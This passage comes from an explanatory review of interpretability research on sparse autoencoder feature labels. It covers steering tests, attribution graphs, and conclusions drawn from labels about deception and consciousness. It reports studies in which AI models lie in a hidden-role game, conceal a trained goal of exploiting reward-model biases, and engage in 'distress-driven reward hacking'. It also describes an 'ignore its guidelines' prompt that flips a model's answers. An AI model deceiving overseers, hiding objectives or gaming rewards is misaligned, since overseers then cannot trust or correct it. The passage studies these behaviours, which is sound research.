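| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer both when this feature was turned down and when it was turned up. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, only turning it down should have had this effect. Someone who tried only negative strengths would therefore have thought the label had passed the test. At +500, the model often switched to a contemplative voice, with phrases such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1000, there were no disclaimers left.

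The last row is weak evidence about the label, because by then the model was hardly producing normal text. Even at +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. The usual automatic check for broken text, which looks for very short answers and immediate repetition, found no problems there. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen noticed the damage only because they also measured how varied the words were.

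They found a cleaner effect in Google's Gemma-2-2B. When they steered a feature labelled as AI self-disclaimer plus comparison with humans at −200 over 36 answers, the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The steered answers were about as varied as unsteered ones, and 88.9% had no heavy repetition.

The example challenges the label less clearly than its text suggests, though. Disclaimers fell only from 97.2% to 61.1%, so most answers contained both a disclaimer and the new voice. The label would also lead people to expect a fall at a negative strength. It seems to describe the disclaimers correctly but leave out the change of voice.

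Some of the mismatch for the Qwen label may come from poor wording rather than from a difference between when the feature activates and what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the feature's four most strongly activating answers to two fresh runs of Claude Opus 4.7, and neither produced "AI self-disclaimer". One produced "introspective self-reflection on personal thoughts, growth, and purpose". Someone who started from that label would not be surprised by a contemplative voice.

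To look for more switches, the researchers applied a pre-registered rule to 50 Qwen features. It flagged one, but that feature's steered answers were strings of words separated by commas. The rule could not detect even the switch the researchers already knew about, so the search doesn't show that switches are rare, and nobody yet knows how common they are. The rule checked for a drop in the words typical of a feature, but on the "self-disclaimer" feature those words became more common. It also required the steered text to be fairly predictable to the unsteered model, which favours repetition over a new voice. At the steering strengths that changed Qwen's style, its answers were already repetitive.

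### Suppressing three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered the "self-disclaimer" feature together with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos", while asking Qwen for practical help, such as a recipe for tomato soup or instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing any one of the three at −500 left these answers intact, but suppressing all three sometimes produced a recipe with the right layout and invented codes, such as "Vc. 100+", in place of content. A strict detector found such placeholders in 7 of 72 answers.

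Three features together also push the model harder than one. The length of the combined direction depends on the cosine similarities between the three, which are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11:

√(3 + 2(−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)) ≈ 1.91.

At a strength of 500, the total push is therefore about 955. As a control, the researchers steered along 50 random directions at a strength of 1,000, which distorted the activations by about the same amount. The random directions made the text less varied, but the researchers found placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 answers, and most of those were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". Five other sets of three features, matched for combined length, produced none in 360 answers. The size of the push alone does not explain the placeholders.

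It is less certain that all three features are needed. With only the philosophy feature suppressed at −1000, 1 of 90 answers contained placeholders. The 95% interval for this result (0.2% to 6.0%) slightly overlaps the interval for the three features together (4.8% to 18.7%). In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing one feature with a matched push damaged 12.5% of practical answers and suppressing three damaged 20.8%, but those intervals overlap heavily. The random directions control for this damage but not for the change of voice.

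Still, nobody would guess from the labels "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos" that these directions were related to soup, and testing each feature separately would not have revealed the connection.

### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

If labels are a good guide to what features do, SAEs with better label scores should also be better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 90 SAEs of five designs, trained on three language models. It scored each SAE's interpretability by the average accuracy of its labels in a detection test.

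For the steering score, they amplified 100 features from each SAE and had a language model give the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the labelled concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5.

Wang and colleagues checked, for every pair of SAEs, whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the SAEs with the fewest active features (τ = 0.54) and disappeared among those with the most, though each of these groups had only 15 SAEs.

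The average steering scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues at least doubled them by choosing features that strongly changed the model's next-token predictions. For each SAE, they kept whichever group of features steered best, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. The size of the improvement had almost no correlation with interpretability (−0.069). Wang and colleagues take this to mean that interpretability matters even less for the features that steer best. But the correlation was calculated from percentage gains, not final scores, and an SAE with a low starting score can easily gain a large percentage.

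The study shows that a high average label score is a poor reason to expect an SAE's features to do what their labels suggest. Because it compares whole SAEs, it cannot show whether a feature with a good label steers better than a feature with a bad label in the same SAE.

### Predicting effects from the weights

Researchers can also predict part of a feature's effect without running any text through the model. A language model scores each next token by taking the dot product of its final activation and a list of numbers for that token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses the feature's direction in place of the final activation. For example, if the direction is (0, 1) and the list for "cold" is (0.2, 2), the dot product is 2, so each unit of activation should raise the score of "cold" by about 2. This estimate ignores later layers and the model's rescaling.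 One Gemma feature promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled", "frozen" and similar words.

A similar comparison on the input side shows which tokens should activate a feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in the early layers mostly matched input tokens, while many in the late layers matched output tokens. Labels based on activating text therefore probably capture what matters about early features better than they do for late ones. This is one argument for writing labels from a feature's effects instead.

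Some features change which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, without promoting any recognisable group of words. A label that names a topic would not describe this role.

Liu and Deng tested their predictions by ablation. They ran the model on the passage that activated a feature most strongly, set the feature to zero, and measured how much the score of its top predicted token changed. They did the same with a control feature that was active at the same position and had a direction of nearly the same length, but no clear group of words. Across 16 layers of two models, the first feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the control.

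Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. The researchers chose the passage where the predicted feature peaked and did not match the control's activation, so removing the control probably changed less. They also measured the effect on a token that only the predicted feature should promote. The predictions came from the weights, not from English labels, but the same method would work for labels, and it avoids adding anything artificial to the model's activations.

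### When steering creates unnatural activations

Strong steering can push a model into states it never reaches on its own. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its method might create internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. If multiplying the activation of a feature labelled "deception" by 50 produces gibberish, the label could still correctly describe what the feature does at normal strength.

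The Qwen results are open to this objection. The activations that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered had an average length of about 1,577, so a push of 1,000 was a large change. Suppression is especially unnatural on a soup recipe, where the feature is barely active. An SAE feature's activation cannot fall below zero, so subtracting 500 times its direction there makes a change the feature could never produce.

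A test can also fail simply because the experimenter steers with the wrong sign. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which the true features were known. An SAE direction matched one of them but pointed the opposite way. When the experimenter steered with the wrong sign, the model's final ReLU set the result to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0 even though the match was correct. Trying both signs would have revealed the error.

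Using only natural values reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because values that are each natural can combine into an activation that isn't. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all of a model's natural activations lie on or inside a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

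Grant and colleagues also found that several common interventions, even replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, shift activations away from their natural distribution. They don't conclude that all such experiments are invalid. A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but harmful if it activates pathways the model doesn't normally use. Whether a shift matters depends on the claim being tested.

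Harmful shifts can make a label pass a test as well as fail one, as in the dispute over directions that work only when patched. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a test for this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary prompt in the study, but an intervention could activate them. Because the researchers could switch the pathways off, they knew which interventions had produced the expected answer for the wrong reason.

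Measuring how far the changed activations were from natural ones did not identify these cases. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", one common distance measure did worse than guessing in all four models. The misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine interventions were.

Checking neurons later in the model worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while holding later neurons within their ranges on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. For example, if the model prefers "she" by 3 points after an intervention, but by only 0.5 with the later neurons held in range, most of the preference depends on unusual activity and the result is suspect. When the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, this check ranked a misleading success as more suspect than a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time.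 It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

The planted pathways don't show how often this happens in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% when the researchers barred the search from using the direction that normally carries the answer.

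Several of these designs help answer the objection. Ablating a feature where it is naturally active, as Liu and Deng did, keeps the change no larger than the activation the model itself produced. Pushing by the same amount in random directions shows how much damage comes from the push alone. Testing several strengths and checking the quality of the text shows whether an effect appears before the model breaks down. Varying the prompt also helps, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts.

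Ablating a "deception" feature may change nothing because other features compensate for it. An experimenter who sees no change should therefore also ablate similar features together with it, and check that some other change at the same layer does alter the model's answer. If that other change alters the answer but ablating the "deception" features together does not, there is good reason to doubt that the model uses them to deceive on this task.

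## Conclusions about models that were drawn from labels

Researchers have used feature labels to argue that language models plan ahead, pursue hidden goals, and may be insincere when they deny being conscious. McDermott's renaming test, which replaces each label with a feature number, is useful for checking how much such a conclusion depends on the labels' wording.

### Features grouped under one name

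In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They claim that the model does this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, while also using a more direct route.

The researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This transcoder is a relative of the SAE and here has 30 million features. They drew an attribution graph of the features that contributed to the output "Austin" and read the passages that activate each one. Then they manually grouped features that had related meanings and played similar roles in the graph. The finished diagram shows these groups, called supernodes, under names such as "Texas" and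 "say a capital".

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge how much their analysis depends on judgment, calling their feature labels "very rough interpretations" and their diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications". For example, one feature labeled "Texas" activates on text about law and government in Texas. The legal part hardly matters for the Dallas prompt, but it could matter a lot for another prompt, and readers who saw only the label would miss it.

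The researchers settled the labels and groups before they ran any interventions, so they could not change a group to make a failed prediction look correct. However, they chose the cases they published from the prompts where the method gave them satisfying insight, which were about a quarter of those they tried.

The interventions support the two-step account. When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they replaced the "Texas" features with that group on the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

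With numbers in place of names, the last result is that replacing group 2 with group 9, which came from the Oakland prompt, changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento. This is still good evidence that something between the city and the answer determines the answer. It is weaker evidence that the state is what determines it, because the researchers separated "California" features from "Oakland" features by reading what activates them. Someone could check this without labels by running the prompt with other Californian cities to see whether group 9 is active on those too.

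The intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so its effects on features before that layer are guaranteed to match the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Their evidence of planning would hold up even better if the features were renamed, because each label names a word that can be checked against the output. The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit", and steering worked only at the line break. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

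The label "known answer", given to a group of features, is harder to defend. These features are active when a prompt mentions a famous person, and they inhibit others that lead the model to say it can't answer. Changing them can make the model act as if it knows something it doesn't. But the label "familiar name" would fit these observations equally well, and only "known answer" suggests that the model has knowledge about its own knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues raise this doubt themselves. In one case, the model apparently recognised a researcher's name, wrongly guessed that it could name one of that person's papers, and made one up.

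### What the named groups leave out

Because the transcoder does not reproduce the original model exactly, each graph has error nodes, which represent the difference between the two on that prompt. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how incomplete the explanation is. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one earlier word and not another. The researchers also prune features and connections that contribute little.

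Suppose the named groups add 5 to the score for "Austin", the error nodes add 4, and the pruned features add 1. A diagram of the named groups would look like a complete chain from question to answer, but it would account for only half of the score. If the error nodes contain a second route to the answer, someone who reads only the names would have no reason to look for it.

Labels have even more influence when a language model does the grouping. The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* has a language model sort features into supernodes by their descriptions. On a set of two-step questions about capitals, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts, and its groups scored as well as human ones on automated measures of interpretability. But any language model has learned that Texas links Dallas to Austin, so it might assemble a "Texas" group from a few loosely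 related descriptions, whether or not the studied model used that step. A good control would be to run the pipeline on prompts where the studied model is known to skip the intermediate step. Grouping by description also merges features that share a label but behave differently, as many "plural nouns" features do.

Birardi and Paulo point out in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that labels based on a corpus are often not tested by causal intervention. Without that test, a label on the graph is closer to a hypothesis than to a result.

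### Deception features and reports of consciousness

The most contested conclusion of this kind comes from Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus, without "abstract, third-person explanations", then asked whether it was "subjectively conscious in this moment" and told it to answer honestly. While it answered, they steered SAE features from Goodfire whose labels concern deception or role-play, such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty", "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona".

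In the main test, each trial steered two to four of these features together. The model produced claims of consciousness in 96% of the 50 trials in which the researchers suppressed the features, and in 16% of the 50 in which they amplified them. If such claims were role-play, one would expect more role-play to produce more of them. Berg and colleagues write that, taken at face value, the result implies that models "may be roleplaying their denials of experience". They do not claim that any model is conscious.

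Without the feature labels, the result is that subtracting some directions makes one answer much more common after one prompt. The effect is large, and it does not depend on one setting, because the researchers also tested single features over a range of strengths. But this result does not show which answer is sincere. Concluding that requires the labels, or something else that links these directions to honesty. Several of the controls are relevant to whether that link exists.

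| Control | Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same steering after a history task, a task about consciousness as a concept, or no task | No reports of experience, whether suppressed or amplified | Suppression makes the model say yes to everything |
| 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions | Truthfulness 0.44 when suppressed, 0.20 when amplified | The features affect only talk about consciousness |
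| Prompts about violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content | Little or no systematic change | Suppression switches off safety training in general |

The first control is the strongest evidence against a general bias towards "yes". It also shows how much the effect depends on the self-referential prompt, which discourages the usual denial by telling the model to avoid third-person explanations such as "I am a program that processes text".

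The TruthfulQA result is the best support for the honesty interpretation, because it links the directions to truthful answers without using their labels. But it compares suppression with amplification, not with the unsteered model. If the unsteered model also scored 0.44, then suppression made it no more truthful and amplification damaged its answers, which strong steering can do for reasons unrelated to honesty. TruthfulQA also has an answer key, unlike the question about consciousness.

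These labels, like those in Anthropic's 2024 steering study, may name only a topic. This explanation is simpler, but nobody seems to have tested it. If it is right, amplifying the features should put talk of fakery into the answer, and an answer about fakery will tend to deny that the awareness is real. Some of the amplified answers fit this pattern. In one, the model calls itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it calls its words "a fabrication of awareness". Other amplified answers are ordinary disclaimers, so the explanation may cover only part of the effect. If it holds, amplifying features about counterfeit goods or stage magic should also reduce claims of consciousness.

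### Critics and replies

One published objection is that steering SAE features often makes models say yes more. In *Does Learning Require Feeling?*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Cameron Berg called this "a real confound" but said the team had used "all sorts of other features as controls" without getting a yes to everything. Berg also cited TruthfulQA and the tests on violent, sexual and political content. The paper's main text reports no steering of unrelated features, so the claim about controls is hard to assess.

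Berg also described a later, unpublished experiment with the same problem, in which fine-tuned models answered yes to all kinds of questions. When the researchers taught the models to answer with meaningless strings instead of "yes" and "no", the effect on reports of consciousness shrank but did not disappear. The same substitution would be a good test of the original steering result.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, objects to treating either answer as evidence. Šekrst studied OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, and counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs. It appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a large web collection similar to the pretraining data, and roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example dialogues used for fine-tuning. The denial therefore comes mostly from text that people chose for fine-tuning the model.

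The finished model, which has about a billion parameters, also changes its answer easily. When asked whether it was conscious, it answered no in 23 of 25 samples. When told to answer in one word without hedging, it answered no in 15 and yes in nine. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19. So a model can change from denial to affirmation without anyone adjusting a deception feature. Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations, which is a problem for sceptics as well as for Berg and colleagues.

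Šekrst also thinks that the model copies the way people write about their experiences without representing this as a performance, a possibility that Berg and colleagues list among their limitations. The role-play features would then not be involved, which would explain why amplifying them doesn't produce more claims of experience. It doesn't explain why suppressing the features produces so many more. That requires a further assumption, such as that the features help to produce the trained denial.

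DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about the labels in *The Secret Agenda*. They had 38 models play a hidden-role game in which lying is the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. They then steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire features. One of these had the label "tactical deception and misdirection methods", as did one of Berg and colleagues' features, so the two are probably the same feature. The model kept lying about its role whether they turned the feature fully down or fully up. None of the other features they found by searching for deception stopped the lies either. But turning down a feature about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

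In Google's Gemma, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

These findings are preliminary, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge. Some models played only a handful of games, and other features may have compensated for the suppressed ones. A model that lies because a game gives it a secret role may also be doing something different from a model that lies about itself. Still, if suppressing a feature doesn't stop a plain lie, it is hard to call a model honest when that feature is suppressed. A feature that mainly represents deception as a topic would fit both these results and those of Berg and colleagues.

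*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses a control that would help here. It steers a group of deception features, then repeats the experiment with random groups of the same size that exclude those features, which gives a null distribution. If none of 99 random groups changes the answers as much as the deception group, the chance of the deception group coming first by luck is 1 in 100. For the consciousness question, comparison groups drawn from features that are active in conversations about AI would be even better. Randomly chosen features may have little to do with the prompt, so a larger effect than theirs would show only that the deception features are relevant, not that they have to do with honesty.

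Later accounts of the finding often omitted its qualifications. The first podcast interview about it, on The Cognitive Revolution, was titled *More Truthful AIs Report Conscious Experience*. The essay *Claude and performative uncertainty* describes the steered model as Llama "at its least deceptive" and bases an argument about Anthropic's training on that description, though it later considers that the features may be inaccurate. Neither description would make sense if the features were identified only by number. The labels are not solely responsible, since Berg and colleagues themselves interpret the features as tracking "representational honesty", but the labels make that interpretation seem like a description of the experiment.

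### Named emotions in system cards

Companies now use named features in system cards, which report tests of new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features and attribution graphs among the "practical tools" of its alignment assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an assessment of the model's welfare. According to the summary in *Section 5*, Anthropic used SAE features and "emotion/persona vectors" to study episodes such as "distress-driven reward hacking", in which the model cheats on a task. Anthropic concludes overall that Mythos Preview is probably "the most psychologically settled model" it has trained.

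That finding also draws on an audit of the model's behaviour, so it would still have some support without the labels. The phrase "distress-driven" depends on them much more. If a number replaced the label, the claim would be that direction 12 becomes more active before the model cheats, and that changing it changes how often the model cheats. Researchers can test both parts, and a company could use direction 12 as a warning sign without deciding what it means. The renamed claim no longer implies that the model is distressed. The summary uses a more careful phrase, "functional emotions", for what influences behaviour, but readers can easily forget the word "functional".

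Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, was "a bit alarmed" that, in the few examples Anthropic had shared, Mythos Preview registered negative valence on the first token of every session, which marks the start of the user's turn. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the first token cannot depend on anything that follows. If every session opens with the same token, the measurement will always be the same, so repeating it adds no evidence, and it can't reflect how the model responds to a particular user. It may still reflect what the model associates with that token. Few people would find the same slightly negative measurement alarming if it were labeled "direction 12" instead of "valence".

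### Removing features that people judged irrelevant

Labels and the reading behind them have also led to conclusions that held up. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to distinguish biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. On a balanced test set, its output matched the person's profession about 62% of the time and their gender about 87% of the time, which showed that it had mostly learned gender.

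The researchers identified 67 features that contributed to the classifier's decisions, looked at what each one responds to and promotes, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Many of the 55 involved gendered language. After the researchers set these features to zero, accuracy on profession rose to about 88%, and the match with gender fell to 54%, close to chance. Removing random features made almost no difference.

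This conclusion passes the renaming test almost completely. Once the list of 55 numbers exists, the experiment can run without any English, and the balanced test set shows whether the list was right. But profession and gender coincided in every training example, so nobody could have written the list from the training data alone, and human interpretation supplied the missing information.

It is less clear how much the labels themselves, meaning the short descriptions, contributed, because the judges looked at the passages and at the tokens that each feature promotes. A judge who saw only the label "words about women" might have made most of the same decisions, or might have removed a feature for nursing that happened to activate mostly on text about women. The study did not compare decisions made from labels alone with decisions made from the passages and tokens.

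Marks, Rager and colleagues could also find out whether they were right, which Berg and colleagues could not. The biographies came with true professions.

### The search for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports a second success. Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting supposed biases in reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during training. One invented bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model also learned not to admit this goal. Four teams then tried to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

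The successful teams' methods included SAE features, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the features, so comparing it with the other teams can't show how much the features helped. The training data included documents that described the biases outright, and a team that suspected the goal for any reason could confirm it by finding them. A feature's label or top examples could suggest what to search for, but the documents were much better evidence.

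Lindsey and colleagues later studied a model with the same kind of hidden goal. They were surprised to find that features related to reward-model biases were active in every text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, even when the subject was unrelated to those biases. These features received direct input from other features that detect this layout. The researchers suggest that training had tied the goal to the assistant's character, and that looking for features tied to that character in this way might help audit other models.

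The labels make this finding interesting. If the features had only numbers, the finding would be that some features are active in all conversations, which must be true of many dull features too. The interpretation is fairly safe here because the researchers already knew what the model had learned. In an ordinary model, a label such as "pleasing graders" on a feature that is always active would only be a good reason to investigate. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method is very likely to miss important safety-relevant computation, so a graph without alarming labels provides little reassurance.

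### Labels as leads

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to make sense of this mixed record. It distinguishes tasks that take a concept as input, such as detecting or steering "deception", from tasks that produce concepts as output, such as finding which concepts influence a classifier.

SAEs have done badly at detecting and steering with concepts that researchers specify in advance. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations. In one, which used 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, SAE features added no predictive power to a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. In the other, which used 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at steering. SAEs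 may do worse partly because their coefficients are computed from the model's activations, so they can't contain more information than the activations do. But none of these simpler methods can list concepts that nobody has thought of.

Marks, Rager and colleagues did not know in advance which features the classifier used, and found out by reading the features. Berg and colleagues started with the concept of deception, searched for features that matched it, and intervened on those. DeLeeuw and colleagues did the same but got a different kind of result.

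Once someone publishes a feature labelled "deception", however, others can use it to act on a known concept. Whoever finds a lead therefore has to confirm it by other means. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show one way to do this in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They passed the answers of different chatbots through Llama 3.3 70B and looked for features that were active more often on one chatbot's answers. They wrote new labels for the top 200 features, because some of the existing ones were bad, and had a language model turn the labels into hypotheses. They then checked every answer for the proposed property.

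One hypothesis was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models, and the check found a difference of 20 percentage points. This claim fully passes the renaming test, because the final measurement comes from the answers and doesn't involve features. A wrong label would have led the researchers to run a useless check, but not to publish a false conclusion. The claim does still depend on a language model judging the answers correctly.

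Some researchers want labels to serve as evidence. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor that predicts whether an AI agent needs to use an outside tool, such as a database, and how risky its next action is. A classifier trained on raw activations predicts better, but they prefer SAE features because an auditor can see which named features caused a warning. They set the top features to zero to test whether the monitor depends on them, and they note that this does not show that the features control the agent's own decision. An auditor who reads that a feature about passwords triggered a warning could easily mistake the cause of the warning for the reason the agent acted.

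### What a keyword search misses

Most people who want to study a known concept start by typing it into a feature directory, and the results depend on which words the explainer happened to use in its labels. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, one set of answers had an organized tone that the others lacked. The feature that revealed this had a label about "Q/A transition points in educational content". It was a useful sign of the tone, but someone searching for "organized" would probably not find it. Neuronpedia's search by meaning can match "lying" with "dishonesty", but it probably won't match "organized" with a label about education.

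The forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* gives a similar example for deception. It reports features that separated answers in which a model concealed something from answers in which it confessed. One was active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on answers that begin by praising the question and then avoid it. The post calls these features "Generic AI Self-Description" and "Appreciative Deflection", so someone who searched for "deception" would have missed both. The post notes that its evidence is only correlational.

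Suppose 40 features in a directory are useful for detecting concealment, and a search for "deception" returns 15 features, including 10 of those 40. The person searching sees only the 15 results. If all 15 are inactive while the model answers a question, it would be a mistake to conclude that the model isn't concealing anything, because the other 30 relevant features were never checked.

Some features may have no label to search. Jiang et al. found descriptions for 61,521 of the 65,536 features in Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, so about 6% had none. They suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features. If so, the missing labels are concentrated among the features that a safety researcher would most want to find. Berg et al. and DeLeeuw et al. also used Goodfire features for this model, so the features they could find by searching may not have been representative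 of the full set.

A researcher can instead start from behaviour, by collecting answers that conceal something and answers that don't, ranking all features by how differently they activate on the two sets, and only then reading the labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues did this with 149 prompts about insider trading, and activations differed visibly between answers that went along with the trade and refusals. They took this as a sign that the SAE had captured "meaningful ethical decision-making patterns".

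In this case the labels give a reason for doubt. In the smaller of the two models studied, the features that best separated the groups had labels such as "Financial trading transactions", "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". Unlike a refusal, an answer that carries out a trade is likely to contain an order with a quantity. The features may therefore have detected trades rather than anything about ethics, which would have been much harder to notice without the labels.

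## Comparisons of other ways to write labels

Ordinary labels summarise a feature's top-activating examples. Several groups have changed this procedure to get less misleading labels and compared the results with ordinary labels. They scored the labels almost entirely with language models or the features' own activations, so these comparisons are much better evidence about the accuracy of labels than about their effect on readers.

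### One feature in three styles

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. The inputs and outputs are related because the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

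Three newer methods would describe such a feature differently. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, and write labels with separate components. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) give each unit several labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues base labels on the words a feature promotes. The labels in this table are invented for illustration.

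| Style | Invented label | Likely mistake by someone who sees only the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "business competition" | Expects the feature to activate on any text about rival firms |
| Structured | "escalating rivalry; between firms, bidders or states; not ordinary competition" | Doesn't learn that the feature promotes "war" |
| Several labels | "shops cutting prices"; "rising takeover bids"; "tariffs between countries" | Counts three unrelated meanings |
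| Effect on output | "war" | Expects the feature to activate on text about armies |

Each of these labels is at least partly true but can lead readers to a different mistake. A label such as "promotes 'war' in text about escalating rivalry" would prevent most of these mistakes, but it is too long for a crowded graph.

### Testing labels on near misses

Ma and colleagues were addressing the problem that automatic labels are often too broad, an error that random test passages rarely expose. Suppose the label "business competition" is tested on ten sentences that activate the feature and ten random ones about gardening or football. The label correctly separates the two groups. Now suppose the random sentences are replaced with ten that are about ordinary competition, such as two shops that want the same customers, but don't activate the feature. The label fits all 20 sentences, so its accuracy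 falls to 50%. McCann's discrimination score, which uses passages from neighbouring features, has a similar purpose.

Ma and colleagues also built an explainer that refines a label over several rounds, following a tree of alternatives. They report that this explainer and the structured format both improve label quality, and that testing on close sentences exposes biases in existing labelling methods. Scores from this harder test can't be compared with scores from random sentences. A method that uses close sentences to write its labels also needs to be tested on new ones, because the labels may exclude only the cases used to write them.

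*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach to check features that seem to represent reasoning. The researchers insert tokens into text to see whether the tokens alone activate a feature, and use a language model to help find counterexamples. They suspect that some of these features respond to cues that often accompany reasoning. *SAGE* (2025) has an AI agent search for errors. The agent proposes several labels, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the activations. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods at predicting activations and at producing text that activates the feature.

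### Labels from a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared ordinary labels with two kinds based on how a feature affects the model's output. For the first, they used the weights to calculate which tokens the feature's direction promotes or suppresses most. For the second, they amplified the feature on 32 short random prompts and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. GPT-4o mini turned each list of tokens into a label. They also combined the methods, either by giving the explainer all the evidence at once or by joining the three finished labels.

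The researchers tested every label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a language model read three sets of text, one written while the researchers steered the feature and two written while they steered other features. It then tried to choose the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

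These are the pass rates for SAE features from the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Evidence for the label | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| Tokens promoted by the direction | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Tokens changed by amplification | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| All three kinds, one label | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| All three kinds, labels joined | 39.1% | 55.5% |

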